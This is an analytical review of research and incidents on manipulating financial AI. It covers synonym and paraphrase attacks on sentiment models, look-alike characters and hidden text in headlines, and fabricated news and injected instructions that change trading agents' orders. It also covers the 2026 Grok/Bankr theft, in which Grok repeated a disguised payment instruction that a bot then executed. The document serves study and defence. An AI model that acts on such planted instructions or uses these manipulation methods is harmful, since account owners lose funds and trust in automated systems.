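Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, attacked three academic models that used tweets and past prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall the next day. Because people can quote other users' tweets but can't edit them, the attacker in the main test could add only one quote of a real tweet, with one word replaced by a near-synonym. This reversed between 12% and 20% of the models' correct predictions. Replacing a word at random reversed between 5% and 12%, and for one model most of the effect didn't depend on choosing the word carefully.

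Xie and colleagues also simulated a $10,000 account that bought shares based on one model's predictions. After about two years, the account held $4,300 with the attack and $7,500 without it. The strategy lost a quarter of its money even without the attack, so a trader would already have had good reason to abandon it.

In IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*, co-author Dakuo Wang says that a manipulator needs no access to an investor's model, but the experiments relied on the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. Computing them requires a copy of the model. Some of the word replacements would also have puzzled a human reader, including one that removed "Buy" from a list of shares to buy.

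The next attacks used language models to rewrite text. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment Spin*, used GPT-3 to fool programs that count positive and negative words, with nearly 99% success on negative sentences, but reported that models like BERT, on which FinBERT is based, remained robust. Leippold and Turetken (2024) overturned that conclusion in *Battle of Transformers*. They used the stronger GPT-4o to paraphrase sentences from three public collections, which changed many of the labels given by FinBERT and by FinGPT, another finance model.

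Johnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means* (journal version, 2026) reports that paraphrasing lowered FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2% to 71.0% on the collection used to train it. FinGPT's accuracy on the same collection fell from 99.2% to 78.5%. On the two other collections, FinBERT changed its label for about half of the attacked sentences, and FinGPT for a little over 40%.

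Both models rely heavily on words such as "rose" and "fell". If Harbour Foods announces that its loss fell to $2 million, this is good news, but a model that associates "fell" with bad results may label it negative. Johnsen points out that some of these mistakes cost more than others. Suppose a share rises 2% on good news and the trading rule would have put $1,000 into it. A neutral label means the owner misses a $20 gain. A negative label may lead the rule to sell short and lose $20, leaving the owner $40 worse off than with a correct label. FinGPT's mistakes were mostly neutral labels, while FinBERT more often reversed its label completely.

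Leippold and Turetken call their attack white-box, meaning that it uses the target model's internals. Johnsen calls it black-box because it needs no gradients. The attacker does still need to know how similar two sentences are according to the target model. That is easy to find out for FinBERT, which anyone can download, but hard for a fund's private model.

Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *FinForesight* (2026) tested research agents that used GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When forecasting questions were reworded with no intent to mislead, 17% to 24% of the forecasts changed materially. Average scores hardly moved, presumably because changes for better and worse cancelled out. An attacker would keep only the harmful rewordings. However, an outsider can usually alter only the news, and the test altered the questions instead.

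*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports the highest success rate. Its method, ChameleonAttack, adds a passage to a text and leaves the existing words unchanged. It uses gradients to find a sequence of tokens that misleads the target model, and a second model then turns that sequence into fluent prose.

The reported 93.4% success rate, for FinBERT on positive tweets, is the highest of 32 results, and the lowest is 84.5%. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever they judge that the model's response has been compromised, a loose definition taken from research on making chatbots break their rules. For a sentiment model, this presumably means a wrong label, which need not lead to a trade or a loss.

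They also tested three kinds of financial agent built on small open models. They report attack success rates of 37% to 53%, which are roughly the falls in accuracy in percentage points. One agent's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

The attacker needs full access to the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a random one, success against FinBERT fell from 92.5% to 12.3%. Retraining FinBERT on adversarial examples lowered the attack's success rate only to 75%.

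It is also unclear how many of the labels counted as errors were wrong, because the alterations may have changed what the texts meant. A language model, not a panel of people, rated how natural the altered texts sounded. The texts scored 0.85 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals, but texts can score well on such a measure because they share a subject. If someone adds a remark about layoffs to a report of rising profits, a model that rates the report as less positive is arguably right.

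### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani and colleagues measured what misread headlines cost a complete trading system. It traded ten large American stocks, including Nvidia and Tesla, with a simulated $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025. Each day a neural network forecast the next day's prices, while a language model matched headlines to companies and scored them. For each stock the system then computed:

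S = w₁F + w₂N

F is the forecast price change, N is the average news score over the past seven days, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The system bought if S was above a threshold, sold short if S was equally far below zero, and otherwise held cash. With FinBERT as the language model, it earned 19.2% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only the price forecast.

The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. In the first version of the attack, look-alike characters in the company's name kept the model from matching the headline to the stock, so the system ignored the news. In the second, hidden text added bad news to the headline. Rizvani and colleagues repeated the simulation for every stock and every day with headlines, about 8,000 runs.

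Look-alike characters made FinBERT miss the company in 5,957 of 6,012 headlines, or 99%. Hidden text reversed the score of about two-thirds. The 14-month return fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with look-alike characters ($37,000 on the original $1 million) and 3.2 points with hidden text ($32,000). In the worst case, altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5%. That loss covers the full 14 months and is closer to 15 points as a yearly rate, although the paper's abstract describes the 17.7 points as an annual loss.

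A single day can do this much damage partly because of the seven-day average. On 1 August 2024, hidden text lowered the average score of the nine headlines in the Nvidia test from 0.50 to −0.89. If the previous six days had averaged 0.50, the seven-day score would have dropped to 0.30 and stayed low for a week.

The effect on the account lasts longer. A system that skips a purchase has more cash the next day and may buy something else, so all its later trades can differ from the ones it would have made. Any money it loses early is also unavailable for later trades.

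This makes the losses hard to interpret. Altering Nvidia's headlines on 29 February, the day after the worst case, raised the final return by 4.6 points. An accidentally missing headline might also have changed the result by several points. If the undisturbed run was luckier than most, almost any disturbance would have lowered the return on average. Deleting headlines at random and rerunning the simulation would show how much of the 3.7 points came from disturbance alone.

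A single wrong score may also usually cost little. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) compared twelve sentiment models and found no statistically significant link between any model's scores and the next day's share returns. If a score doesn't predict returns, reversing it loses no money on average beyond the cost of any extra trades. Rizvani and colleagues' system did earn more with news than without it, but that is one result from one period.

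Even a real loss would be hard to notice, since ordinary price movements could explain a shortfall of 3.7 points over 14 months. To measure the loss, the owner would have to rerun the whole period with the original headlines, which nobody would do unless they suspected that someone had altered them.

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models from 2025 or earlier. Some results:

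| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched to the right company, before and after look-alike characters | Scores reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 91% → 11% | 85% |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90% → 1% | 66% |
| o3 | 16.8% | 97% → 88% | 40% |
| o3 Pro | 16.5% | 95% → 46% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 95% → 50% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 15.2% | 91% → 12% | 86% |

OpenAI's o3 often detected the foreign characters and restored the name, and look-alike characters changed its final return by only half a point on average. But o3 Pro, which costs more, did much worse, so a higher price didn't reliably mean better protection.

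The finance models earned the most without an attack and were among the easiest to mislead. FinBERT's return was 2.4 points higher than o3's, but one look-alike attack lowered it by an average of 3.7 points. On these figures, an owner should prefer o3 only if the chance of such an attack during the 14 months is above roughly 70%. This threshold assumes FinBERT's lead is real, but a gap of that size over one period could easily be luck.

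### What the attacker needs

Rizvani and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the headline before it reaches the victim. They suggest a rogue editor, someone who intercepts the news on its way to the trading system, or, less plausibly, a breach at a news vendor. They also let the attacker alter every headline about the chosen stock that day. An editor at one outlet might control only one of the nine Nvidia headlines. Reversing only the first would have moved the seven-day score from 0.50 to 0.47, which would rarely change a trade.

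In *tripping up sentiment indicators*, Klement raises the same objection to Leippold and Turetken's attack. Hedge funds usually take their news from established feeds, so an outsider would have to break into one. Klement worries more about journalists, who might change a model's score unintentionally through their choice of words.

To find out whether people in finance considered their attack realistic, Rizvani and colleagues invited 83 professionals to take a survey in September 2025. Of the 27 who answered, 19 said it was at least somewhat common for their industry to use AI for news sentiment or news-driven trading. Twenty-four thought it somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade. But the question covered any manipulated or malicious news, including an ordinary false story, so the answers are little evidence that invisible edits in particular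 could do this. Sixteen respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news, which makes it harder for an outsider to plant an altered headline.

Altered text more easily reaches owners who collect their own news. They often use scraping libraries, ready-made programs that extract text from web pages. Rizvani and colleagues checked the mid-2025 versions of four popular libraries. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None of the four replaced look-alike characters by default. QuantConnect, OpenBB and Backtrader, three platforms for building or testing trading programs, did little or no text cleaning of their own.

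Cleaning the text first would stop much of this. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changed the Cyrillic characters back to Latin ones. It stopped their look-alike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, but the test was easy because the filter reversed the same substitutions the attack had made. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for computer text, publishes lists of easily confused characters. A broader filter could start from these lists, which *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes, but it would sometimes damage genuine headlines. A vertical bar can stand in for a lower-case L, for example, but Rizvani and colleagues found a genuine J.P. Morgan headline that used one as punctuation.

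Many language models now do some of this cleaning unprompted. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular models can recognise look-alike characters and restore the originals, although they still fail on a few substitutions that people read easily.

Hidden text takes more care to remove. A program that strips out the page's formatting codes but keeps all the words makes the problem worse by turning the hidden words into ordinary text. Extracting only what a browser would display is safer, but a simple filter will miss some of the many ways to hide words. Rizvani and colleagues want news vendors to keep both the raw headline and an image of it as displayed, so that investigators can compare them later.

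Cleaning does nothing against rewording, because a paraphrase contains only ordinary, visible words. It also leaves a plainly false story untouched. Companies are best placed to use rewording, because they write their own press releases and don't have to break into anything. Johnsen notes that a company could easily test different phrasings on a sentiment model and publish the one that made bad results look neutral. Look-alike characters in a press release would be evidence of manipulation, but a carefully chosen synonym looks like normal public relations work.

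## Fabricated news against agents that place orders

A plainly worded lie can mislead an agent even if it contains no hidden characters or carefully chosen synonyms. Several researchers have tested such lies on agents whose language model chooses which orders to place. Wang and Saxena's attack study gives the most detailed results. Their attacker can only post text in public, and the victim is their 130-line agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

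### How the benchmark works

Wang and Saxena first asked the agent what it would do with each of 15 American stocks on an ordinary day, when it owned none of them. It chose to buy five and leave the other ten alone. They then added one piece of false text to the day's news and asked again, ten times per stock. They counted an attack as successful whenever the agent's action or the number of shares changed:

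success rate = runs with a changed action or quantity / all runs

If the agent had planned not to trade Apple and the false text made it buy in seven runs out of ten, the success rate was 70%. About 95% of the successes changed the action, and the rest changed only the quantity. Some of these changes might not have led to a trade, such as a switch from "hold" to "sell" by an agent that owned nothing.

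The main test covered 6,750 decisions, using 25 false texts and, for comparison, 20 injected instructions. Smaller tests of events, wording and other models bring the total to about 10,000 decisions. In most of them, the planted text came at the end of the news, under a marker that flagged it as adversarial. A real attacker would leave the marker out, so Wang and Saxena regard their main figures as conservative.

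### Why false evidence worked better than instructions

False information changed 62% of decisions and injected instructions changed 14%.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One invented event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 62% |
| A few selected facts | 53% |
| A claim that sentiment has shifted | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
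| Claims of authority over the agent's role | 23% |
| Orders to replace its instructions | 17% |
| Attempts to get around its trading rules | 9% |
| Attempts to misuse its tools | 7% |
| **All injected instructions** | **14%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's instructions. The owner has prompted the agent to follow trends and take account of news. A stranger's order to drop that goal conflicts with the prompt, and the agent usually follows the prompt. A report that a chief executive has been arrested doesn't conflict with the prompt, because it is the kind of information the agent has been told to use.

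The explanation is plausible, but 14% probably understates the danger of injected instructions. The agent had no tools, so attempts to misuse tools could not work as intended, and excluding those attempts raises the average to 16%. The rate also varied widely, from zero for Apple to more than half for both Amazon and Nebius, a cloud computing company. It averaged 19% where the agent had planned to hold and 3% where it had planned to buy.

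Na and colleagues found the opposite order in a multi-agent system built on GPT-4.1. When a tenth of the incoming content was tampered with, fabricated news succeeded on 19% to 22% of the days when it could have, and instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded on 24% to 30%. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. An agent that resists one kind of attack may therefore not resist the other, and false news may not always be the greater threat.

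The 62% may also include decisions that any extra text would have changed. The agent never changed its decision on unaltered inputs, which rules out ordinary randomness, but Wang and Saxena acknowledge that simply adding a paragraph could have had an effect. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) measured that effect in a related task, in which small open models read news and estimated the probability of real events, such as a cryptocurrency company becoming insolvent. Of the forecasts that could cross the 50% line, one fabricated article per question moved 56% across it, and five moved 74%. Five articles on the same subject that favoured neither answer still moved 30%. No comparable figure exists for the trading agent.

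### Which stories changed the decision

Success depended heavily on what the agent had planned to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when it had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy. Invented events changed 69% of planned holds and 100% of planned buys. Wang and Saxena suggest that false indicators can create a reason to trade where the agent saw none, but can't prevent a purchase that the real indicators support.

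A simpler explanation for the agent's apparent resistance may be that the false indicators supported what it already planned to do. The only example of them in the paper favours buying, which would not change the decision of an agent that was going to buy anyway. Three of the five stocks that the agent had planned to buy had identical overall success rates of 40%, as would happen if the same ten of the 25 texts worked every time and the others never did.

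The choice of stock mattered more than the type of manipulation. The average rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, although the agent had planned to hold both.

In a second test, Wang and Saxena used 22 stories based on events known to move share prices. The stories changed 55% of decisions overall.

| Kind of event | Average | Most and least effective story |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% | Export controls 87%, SEC investigation 29% |
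| Executives, insiders and short sellers | 64% | Insider purchase 78%, finance chief's exit 44% |
| Takeovers and other corporate actions | 58% | Friendly takeover 78%, blocked takeover 40% |
| Unusual activity in options | 54% | Heavy buying 73%, expected squeeze 36% |
| The wider economy | 49% | One story, about inflation |
| Profits, forecasts and analysts | 46% | Profits above forecasts 71%, below forecasts 22% |
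| General mood about the stock | 26% | Positive 29%, negative 22% |

Good news worked better than matching bad news in every pair, probably more because the agent held no shares than because the model was optimistic. A false report of high profits can persuade an agent with cash to buy, but an agent with no shares can do little in response to a false report of low profits. The low figures for bad news therefore don't show that an agent with a portfolio is safe from it.

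The benchmark provides little information about such an agent. When Wang and Saxena gave it an existing position in each of five stocks, the attack's success rate was zero. The agent had already planned to sell all five, so there was no decision to hold or buy that false bad news could reverse.

Of the 543 decisions that the event stories changed, 474 (87%) became the action the attacker wanted. In another 60, the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news but did not sell, which also suits an attacker who wants the price to fall. Only nine changes worked against the attacker. Stories about mood produced the intended action only about half the time, so a vague rumour mostly adds noise to an agent's trading.

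### What the agent checked

Two short texts about an executive's misconduct changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. Neither text named a company, so Wang and Saxena repeated the test with the stock's symbol added, and the decision still changed every time. Treating each stock as one independent trial, they estimated that the true rate of changed decisions for such stocks is between 78% and 100%.

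Small changes in wording could stop these texts from working. The success rate of an invented arrest report fell from 100% to 0% when Wang and Saxena removed either its named source or its signs of urgency, without changing the claim itself. Adding a statement that the report was unconfirmed reduced success by 60% to 80%, and the length of the text made little difference.

This result is tentative because Wang and Saxena tried each text on a single stock, with five runs per wording. Lu and Zhang found no such sensitivity in their forecasting models: the same articles moved the probability by 21 percentage points whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure website. But Lu and Zhang replaced one publisher's label with another, while Wang and Saxena deleted the source from the sentence, and a model could easily respond to the second change but not the first. The different results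 may therefore not support Wang and Saxena's conclusion that a trading agent weighs attribution in a way that a forecaster doesn't.

Wang and Saxena's survey of trading designs also weakens the conclusion. In it, an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation made newer models sell in most or all cases, so an agent may demand a named source for one story but not for another.

The agent reliably checked which company a story was about. When Wang and Saxena showed it a story about one company while it was deciding on another, only 7% of decisions changed. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each stock, which takes little effort. Nearly all the exceptions involved Nvidia, where stories about Apple, Tesla or Amazon changed about a third of decisions. Stories about Amazon also sometimes changed decisions on Google. Some of this is reasonable, since bad news about a large customer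 or a competitor can affect a company.

Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the news feed, and the false story still succeeded in all 60 runs. However, the extra headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the story. In a real feed, an arrest that only one account had reported would look increasingly odd as other coverage of the company arrived.

### Other models

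GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was cheap even then, so better models might be harder to fool. Wang and Saxena replayed five strong texts on the larger GPT-4o, and the average success rate fell from 65% to 44%. GPT-4o detected that the false indicators contradicted the real ones in its input, and the false ones never changed its decision. The invented events, which nothing in the input contradicted, still succeeded 93% of the time.

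GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 45%. It ignored invented bad news about two stocks it did not own, while GPT-4o-mini had reacted to the same texts every time. For three stocks it did own, the bad news changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions. The false indicators also misled GPT-5 60% of the time. A more capable model is evidently not always harder to deceive, though five texts and five stocks are a small sample.

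In another comparison, Wang and Saxena tested models from three companies on the 12 event stories that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini. They presented the stories in two ways. The labelled version came at the end of the news with the adversarial marker, while the blended version came first and looked like any other headline.

| Model | Labelled | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
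| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A test that used only labelled stories would have rated Claude as immune. Claude apparently discounted stories that carried the warning, whereas GPT-4.1-mini behaved as if the warning weren't there. The story's position changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. Either way, 46% is the more useful figure for an owner, because people who plant false stories don't label them.

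These rates also depend on the details of the test. The 12 stories were the most effective on GPT-4o-mini, but in labelled form they changed only 34% of its decisions on these three stocks, compared with 55% for all 22 stories on all 15 stocks.

### Four old hoaxes and three newer models

In their survey of designs, Wang and Saxena tested more recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. This time the agent owned 300 shares, which it could sell. They combined nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, with other market conditions, and added either no headline or the one about an SEC investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold in 77% of cases, almost always the whole position. Luna never traded without a headline. In the benchmark, where the agent owned nothing, a false report of an SEC investigation changed only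 29% of decisions.

Wang and Saxena then replayed four hoaxes that had appeared during or shortly before real trading hours, and asked each model for 162 decisions per hoax.

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |
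| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

As a careful trader would, Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon items, and in 307 of those replies it wrote that the report needed confirmation. None of its replies on the Emulex release said this, perhaps because a press release appears to come from the company itself. Luna's caution seems to depend on the kind of source or event, so an attacker could look for a kind of fabricated news that it accepts without confirmation.

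The Associated Press tweet also revealed a problem with using famous hoaxes as tests. Gemini sold in 96% of decisions when Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". When they restored the name, it sold in only 28%, and in 98 of the 116 decisions in which it didn't sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently recognised the event from its training data. A model may therefore pass a test on well-known hoaxes only because they were in its training data, which won't help it detect a new one.

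### Two tests that followed the agent's returns

A changed decision doesn't always lose money, so some researchers also measured the agents' returns. Yan and colleagues gave agents a simulated $5,000 to trade stocks in the Nasdaq-100, a technology-heavy index of about 100 large companies, during one October. The adaptive agent, which chose its own tools, earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% when fabricated stories replaced the news about selected companies. With the fabricated stories, it earned $317 less than with real news and $128 less than with no news.

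Real news also led the agent to take larger positions. Its largest holding reached 80% of the account, compared with 39% without news, and stayed almost as high when the news was false. The agent had learned to bet heavily on news stories but had not become better at telling which were true.

Yan and colleagues tried several more intrusive attacks:

| Condition | Adaptive agent | Fixed-stage agent |
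|---|---|---|
| No attack, no added news | 7.81% | 0.91% |
| Fabricated news | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Reversed signals in the owner's prompt | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| Invented trades in the agent's records | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| False reports of what the agent owns | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The fixed-stage agent earned more with fabricated news than in its clean run. Yan and colleagues describe the two results as close, but their own figures don't seem to support this. False reports of its holdings raised the adaptive agent's return, because it kept buying a rising stock that it was told it didn't own. The same kind of attack ruined the fixed-stage agent, which kept selling shares it no longer had and built up an enormous short position. Yan and colleagues also fed an agent false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple falling about 60% and recovering the next day. The agent bought during the false crash, sold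 everything during the false recovery, and on the third day mistakenly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio.

The experiment covered a single month and had no trading costs, so it can't show how much money false news loses an agent in general. With up to 80% of the account in one stock, one lucky or unlucky choice could account for the whole gap between 11.59% and 5.26%. The experiment is better evidence that false news changes how an agent trades than of how much the agent loses.

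The Bitcoin experiment in *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar weakness. It used a program that made small changes to genuine news, such as altering a figure or reversing the direction of a price move. The program discarded versions that strayed too far from the original or that a detector flagged as suspicious. After each round, it made more use of the changes that had affected the agent's decisions. Over 60 days in March and April 2023, the altered news changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%).

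In this study, altered stories made up 69% of the news that the agent retrieved, and the attacker could also add biases such as overconfidence to the agent's prompt. Someone who posts on a public forum can't control that much of the news, change the prompt, or learn how the agent responded. Without the biased prompts, the rate was 23.33%, or 14 decisions, so most of the effect did not come from those prompts. However, the results with and without them differ by only two decisions.

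The attack lowered the agent's return only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three rival attacks changed between 15% and 22% of decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.73%. Over two months of trading a volatile asset, a few accidental trades can affect the return more than whether the news was true.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The studies report rates from about 20% to over 60%, but they measure different things.

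| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One item in the news | Any change of action or quantity | 62% |
| Na and colleagues | A tenth of the news | The decision becomes the attacker's target | 19–22% |
| Liu and colleagues | 69% of the retrieved news and part of the prompt | Any change of decision | 27% |
| Lu and Zhang | One article per question | The forecast crosses 50% | 56% |

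The definition of success alone can change an attack's measured success rate several-fold. Suppose an agent would normally buy on four days, hold on four and sell on two, and an attacker wants it to sell. The false news turns three of the purchases into holds and one into a sale, and changes nothing else. By Wang and Saxena's definition, the attack succeeded on four of the ten days, or 40%. Na and colleagues would exclude the two days when the agent would have sold anyway and count only the new sale, which gives one in eight, or 12.5%.

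The agents themselves also differed. Na and colleagues tested a team of agents in which others could overrule the one that read the false news, a design also proposed as a defence. In attacks meant to trigger a purchase, raising the tampered share from 10% to 80% increased the success rate only from 19% to 31%. The larger amount of false news had less effect on this team than a single item had on Wang and Saxena's agent.

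Wang and Saxena's rate also applies only to posts that reach the model. The news software might not collect an outsider's post, or might rank it too low to pass on. Lu and Zhang included this step and found that their search software retrieved 84% of the fabricated articles. These articles scored 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because they were written to match the question. A feed limited to a few established publishers would presumably let far fewer through.

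### The strongest models of late 2026

No published trading test with fabricated news seems to cover the strongest models available at the end of 2026, including the GPT-6 models that Robinhood's customers can choose. The three models in the hoax replays were recent, but they were the smaller, faster versions that companies sell at lower prices. Wang and Saxena's argument for testing fast, cheap models doesn't apply to an owner who trades once a day.

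*Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested whether agents could tell new and important information from noise, using genuine articles and company documents. The results give some idea of how much the model version matters. GPT-5.6 Luna mistook noise for important news in 14.6% of cases, compared with 1.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Luna's behaviour in the hoax replays is therefore a poor guide to Sol's, and neither model's behaviour can be reliably predicted from a high price or a famous name.

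Even Sol's 1.0% is only weak evidence that it would resist fabricated news. A fabricated report of an arrest would be both new and important if it were true, so an agent could pass this test perfectly and still believe the report. The ability to search for confirmation before trading might help the strongest models, but the agents in these experiments mostly lacked it.

### Whether selling is a mistake

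All these studies count a changed decision as a success for the attacker, but news of a real arrest should change an agent's decision too. As with the false United Airlines story, the right choice depends on how likely the report is to be true and how far the price has already fallen.

Suppose an agent owns 300 shares of Harbour Foods at $50, worth $15,000, when an unconfirmed report says that the SEC is investigating the company. Wang and Saxena find that such an investigation usually lowers the share price by 6.5%, which would cost the agent $975. If the agent sells at once and buys the shares back when the company denies the report, it loses $22.50 to the spread and price impact, as in the earlier example. Selling is therefore worthwhile if the report has more than about a 2% chance of being true, and with a threshold that low, it is sensible for the agent to sell before checking.

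Now suppose other traders have already pushed the price down 6%, to $47. Selling can save the agent only another $75 if the report is true. If the report is false and the price recovers, the agent has given up $900. It should now sell only if it is at least 92% sure the report is true. A slow agent will often be in this situation.

The newer models did not make this distinction. DeepSeek and Gemini sold everything in every case Wang and Saxena tried, whether the price had just risen 6% or fallen 6%. Some of those sales would have been reasonable and others very hard to justify, so the mistake was reacting to the headline the same way at every price.

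When fabricated news is cheap to produce, the cost of even small precautions adds up. At $22.50 each, 34 false alarms a year would cost the agent $765, more than the $750 gained from a 5% edge on $15,000. A true report can also hurt agents if many of them sell together. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, investors whose agents sold after a genuine 8% fall in value ended up four to six percentage points behind those who had held on.

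## Injected instructions and emptied wallets

A trading agent that obeys a stranger's instruction to send its money away can end up with nothing, whereas one that believes a false report still has the shares it overpaid for or the cash from shares it sold too cheaply. In the last Harbour Foods example, the agent owned $15,000 of shares and risked losing $900 by selling late on a false report. If it instead held $15,000 in tokens that it could transfer, it could lose all of them to one planted instruction. Such an instruction would cause the same average loss as the false report if it worked only 6% as often.

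The recipient of a transfer also needs no capital or favourable price, and keeps nearly everything the victim loses. Blockchain payments are usually final. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that once a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, recovery depends on the other party, public pressure or law enforcement.

An attacker can also steal through a trade. They could create a worthless token, keep nearly all of it, and plant an instruction for the agent to buy it. The public ledger would show an ordinary purchase, but the agent would have swapped its money for something it couldn't resell.

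### What a theft requires

An outsider can use injected instructions to steal from an agent if the agent reads text that strangers can write, it can move funds, and nothing outside the model checks the transfer. An agent that can only place orders at a broker can't pay a stranger, though it may still trade badly. If separate software rejects any recipient the owner hasn't approved, an attacker gains much less by misleading the model.

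An owner may give an agent access to funds without meaning to. Wang and Saxena examined seven open-source trading designs and found that two run code written by the model directly on the owner's computer, without isolating it. If the computer stores a wallet's private key, that code might be able to read it, even if the owner never gave the agent a way to make payments.

Wang and Saxena's 14% success rate for injected instructions says little about how often theft would succeed, because their agent could not move money.

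### Grok and Bankr

The best-documented theft took place on X on 4 May 2026. Bankr lets people trade and send crypto tokens by writing public posts to its bot, Bankrbot. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers other users in public. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said nobody at xAI administered the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

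The wallet had filled up because of an earlier episode in March 2025, when a user asked Grok to name a new token, Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot created it. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that Grok's wallet didn't hold enough of Bankr's own tokens to qualify for token creation, so someone from Bankr's community sent it the rest. Users then got Grok to launch 16 more tokens, and the wallet collected over half a million dollars in trading fees.

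Nobody had stolen anything, and the OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) classifies the episode as a hazard, not an incident. The headline is exaggerated, since Grok had only answered people's questions. But the founder told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet", and Bankrbot stopped responding to it.

By May 2026 Bankrbot was responding again. An attacker disguised a payment instruction so that Grok repeated it in plain English in a public reply, and Bankrbot carried out the instruction as if the wallet's owner had given it. The attacker received three billion DRB and quickly sold them. BeInCrypto values the tokens at between $150,000 and $174,000, and CryptoSlate at between $155,000 and $200,000. Security engineers call a program in Bankrbot's position a confused deputy, because it has authority that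 the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf.

The founder said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had ignored Grok's replies, and that a full rewrite of the software had left this protection out. The protection was presumably the block from March 2025, though the founder now described its purpose as stopping one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection*, a blog post by a security firm, asserts that Bankr deliberately turned the safeguard off. In the statements reported by CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto, the founder doesn't say the removal was deliberate, and the statements are at least as consistent with an oversight.

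Bankr said about 80% of the money had been returned, which left about $35,000 missing at BeInCrypto's higher valuation. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after the token's community had obtained the attacker's personal details. An attacker who was harder to identify might have kept all of it.

According to CryptoSlate, account owners could already restrict their wallets, for example by switching off commands that arrived through replies on X. Nobody at xAI ran this wallet, so there was probably nobody to use those settings. The case is also unusual because Grok never decided to trade anything. It is good evidence about linking a chatbot to a payment system, but weaker evidence about trading agents whose owners watch them.

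SlowMist, a blockchain security company, lists a larger Bankr loss in its register of crypto hacks, with $440,000 stolen from 14 users' wallets. The entry describes the same weakness between Grok and Bankrbot, but its figures don't match accounts of the 4 May attack, so this was probably a separate one. Bankr promised to repay the users in full.

An instruction can also spread when agents read each other's posts. If n agents read a channel and each obeys a planted instruction with probability p, one compromised agent compromises n × p others on average. With ten readers, a p of 12% means each compromised agent compromises 1.2 more, so the instruction tends to spread, while at 8% it tends to die out. Using published success rates, Wang and Saxena calculate that ten readers are enough for an outbreak even with the most resistant of the leading models in one recent test. To spread, the instruction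 would also have to make each agent repeat it, which a simple request for money does not do.

### A hacked control panel, a contest and a mistake

News reports often group different kinds of losses together as cases of someone tricking an AI out of its money. AIXBT, a bot that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth roughly $100,000, in March 2025. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* reports that the bot paid after two malicious replies. But its maintainer said that a hacker had broken into the operators' control panel and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". If so, the intruder gave orders through a channel the bot was supposed to obey, and a model that resisted every manipulation attempt on X could still have paid. The maintainer is the only source for this explanation.

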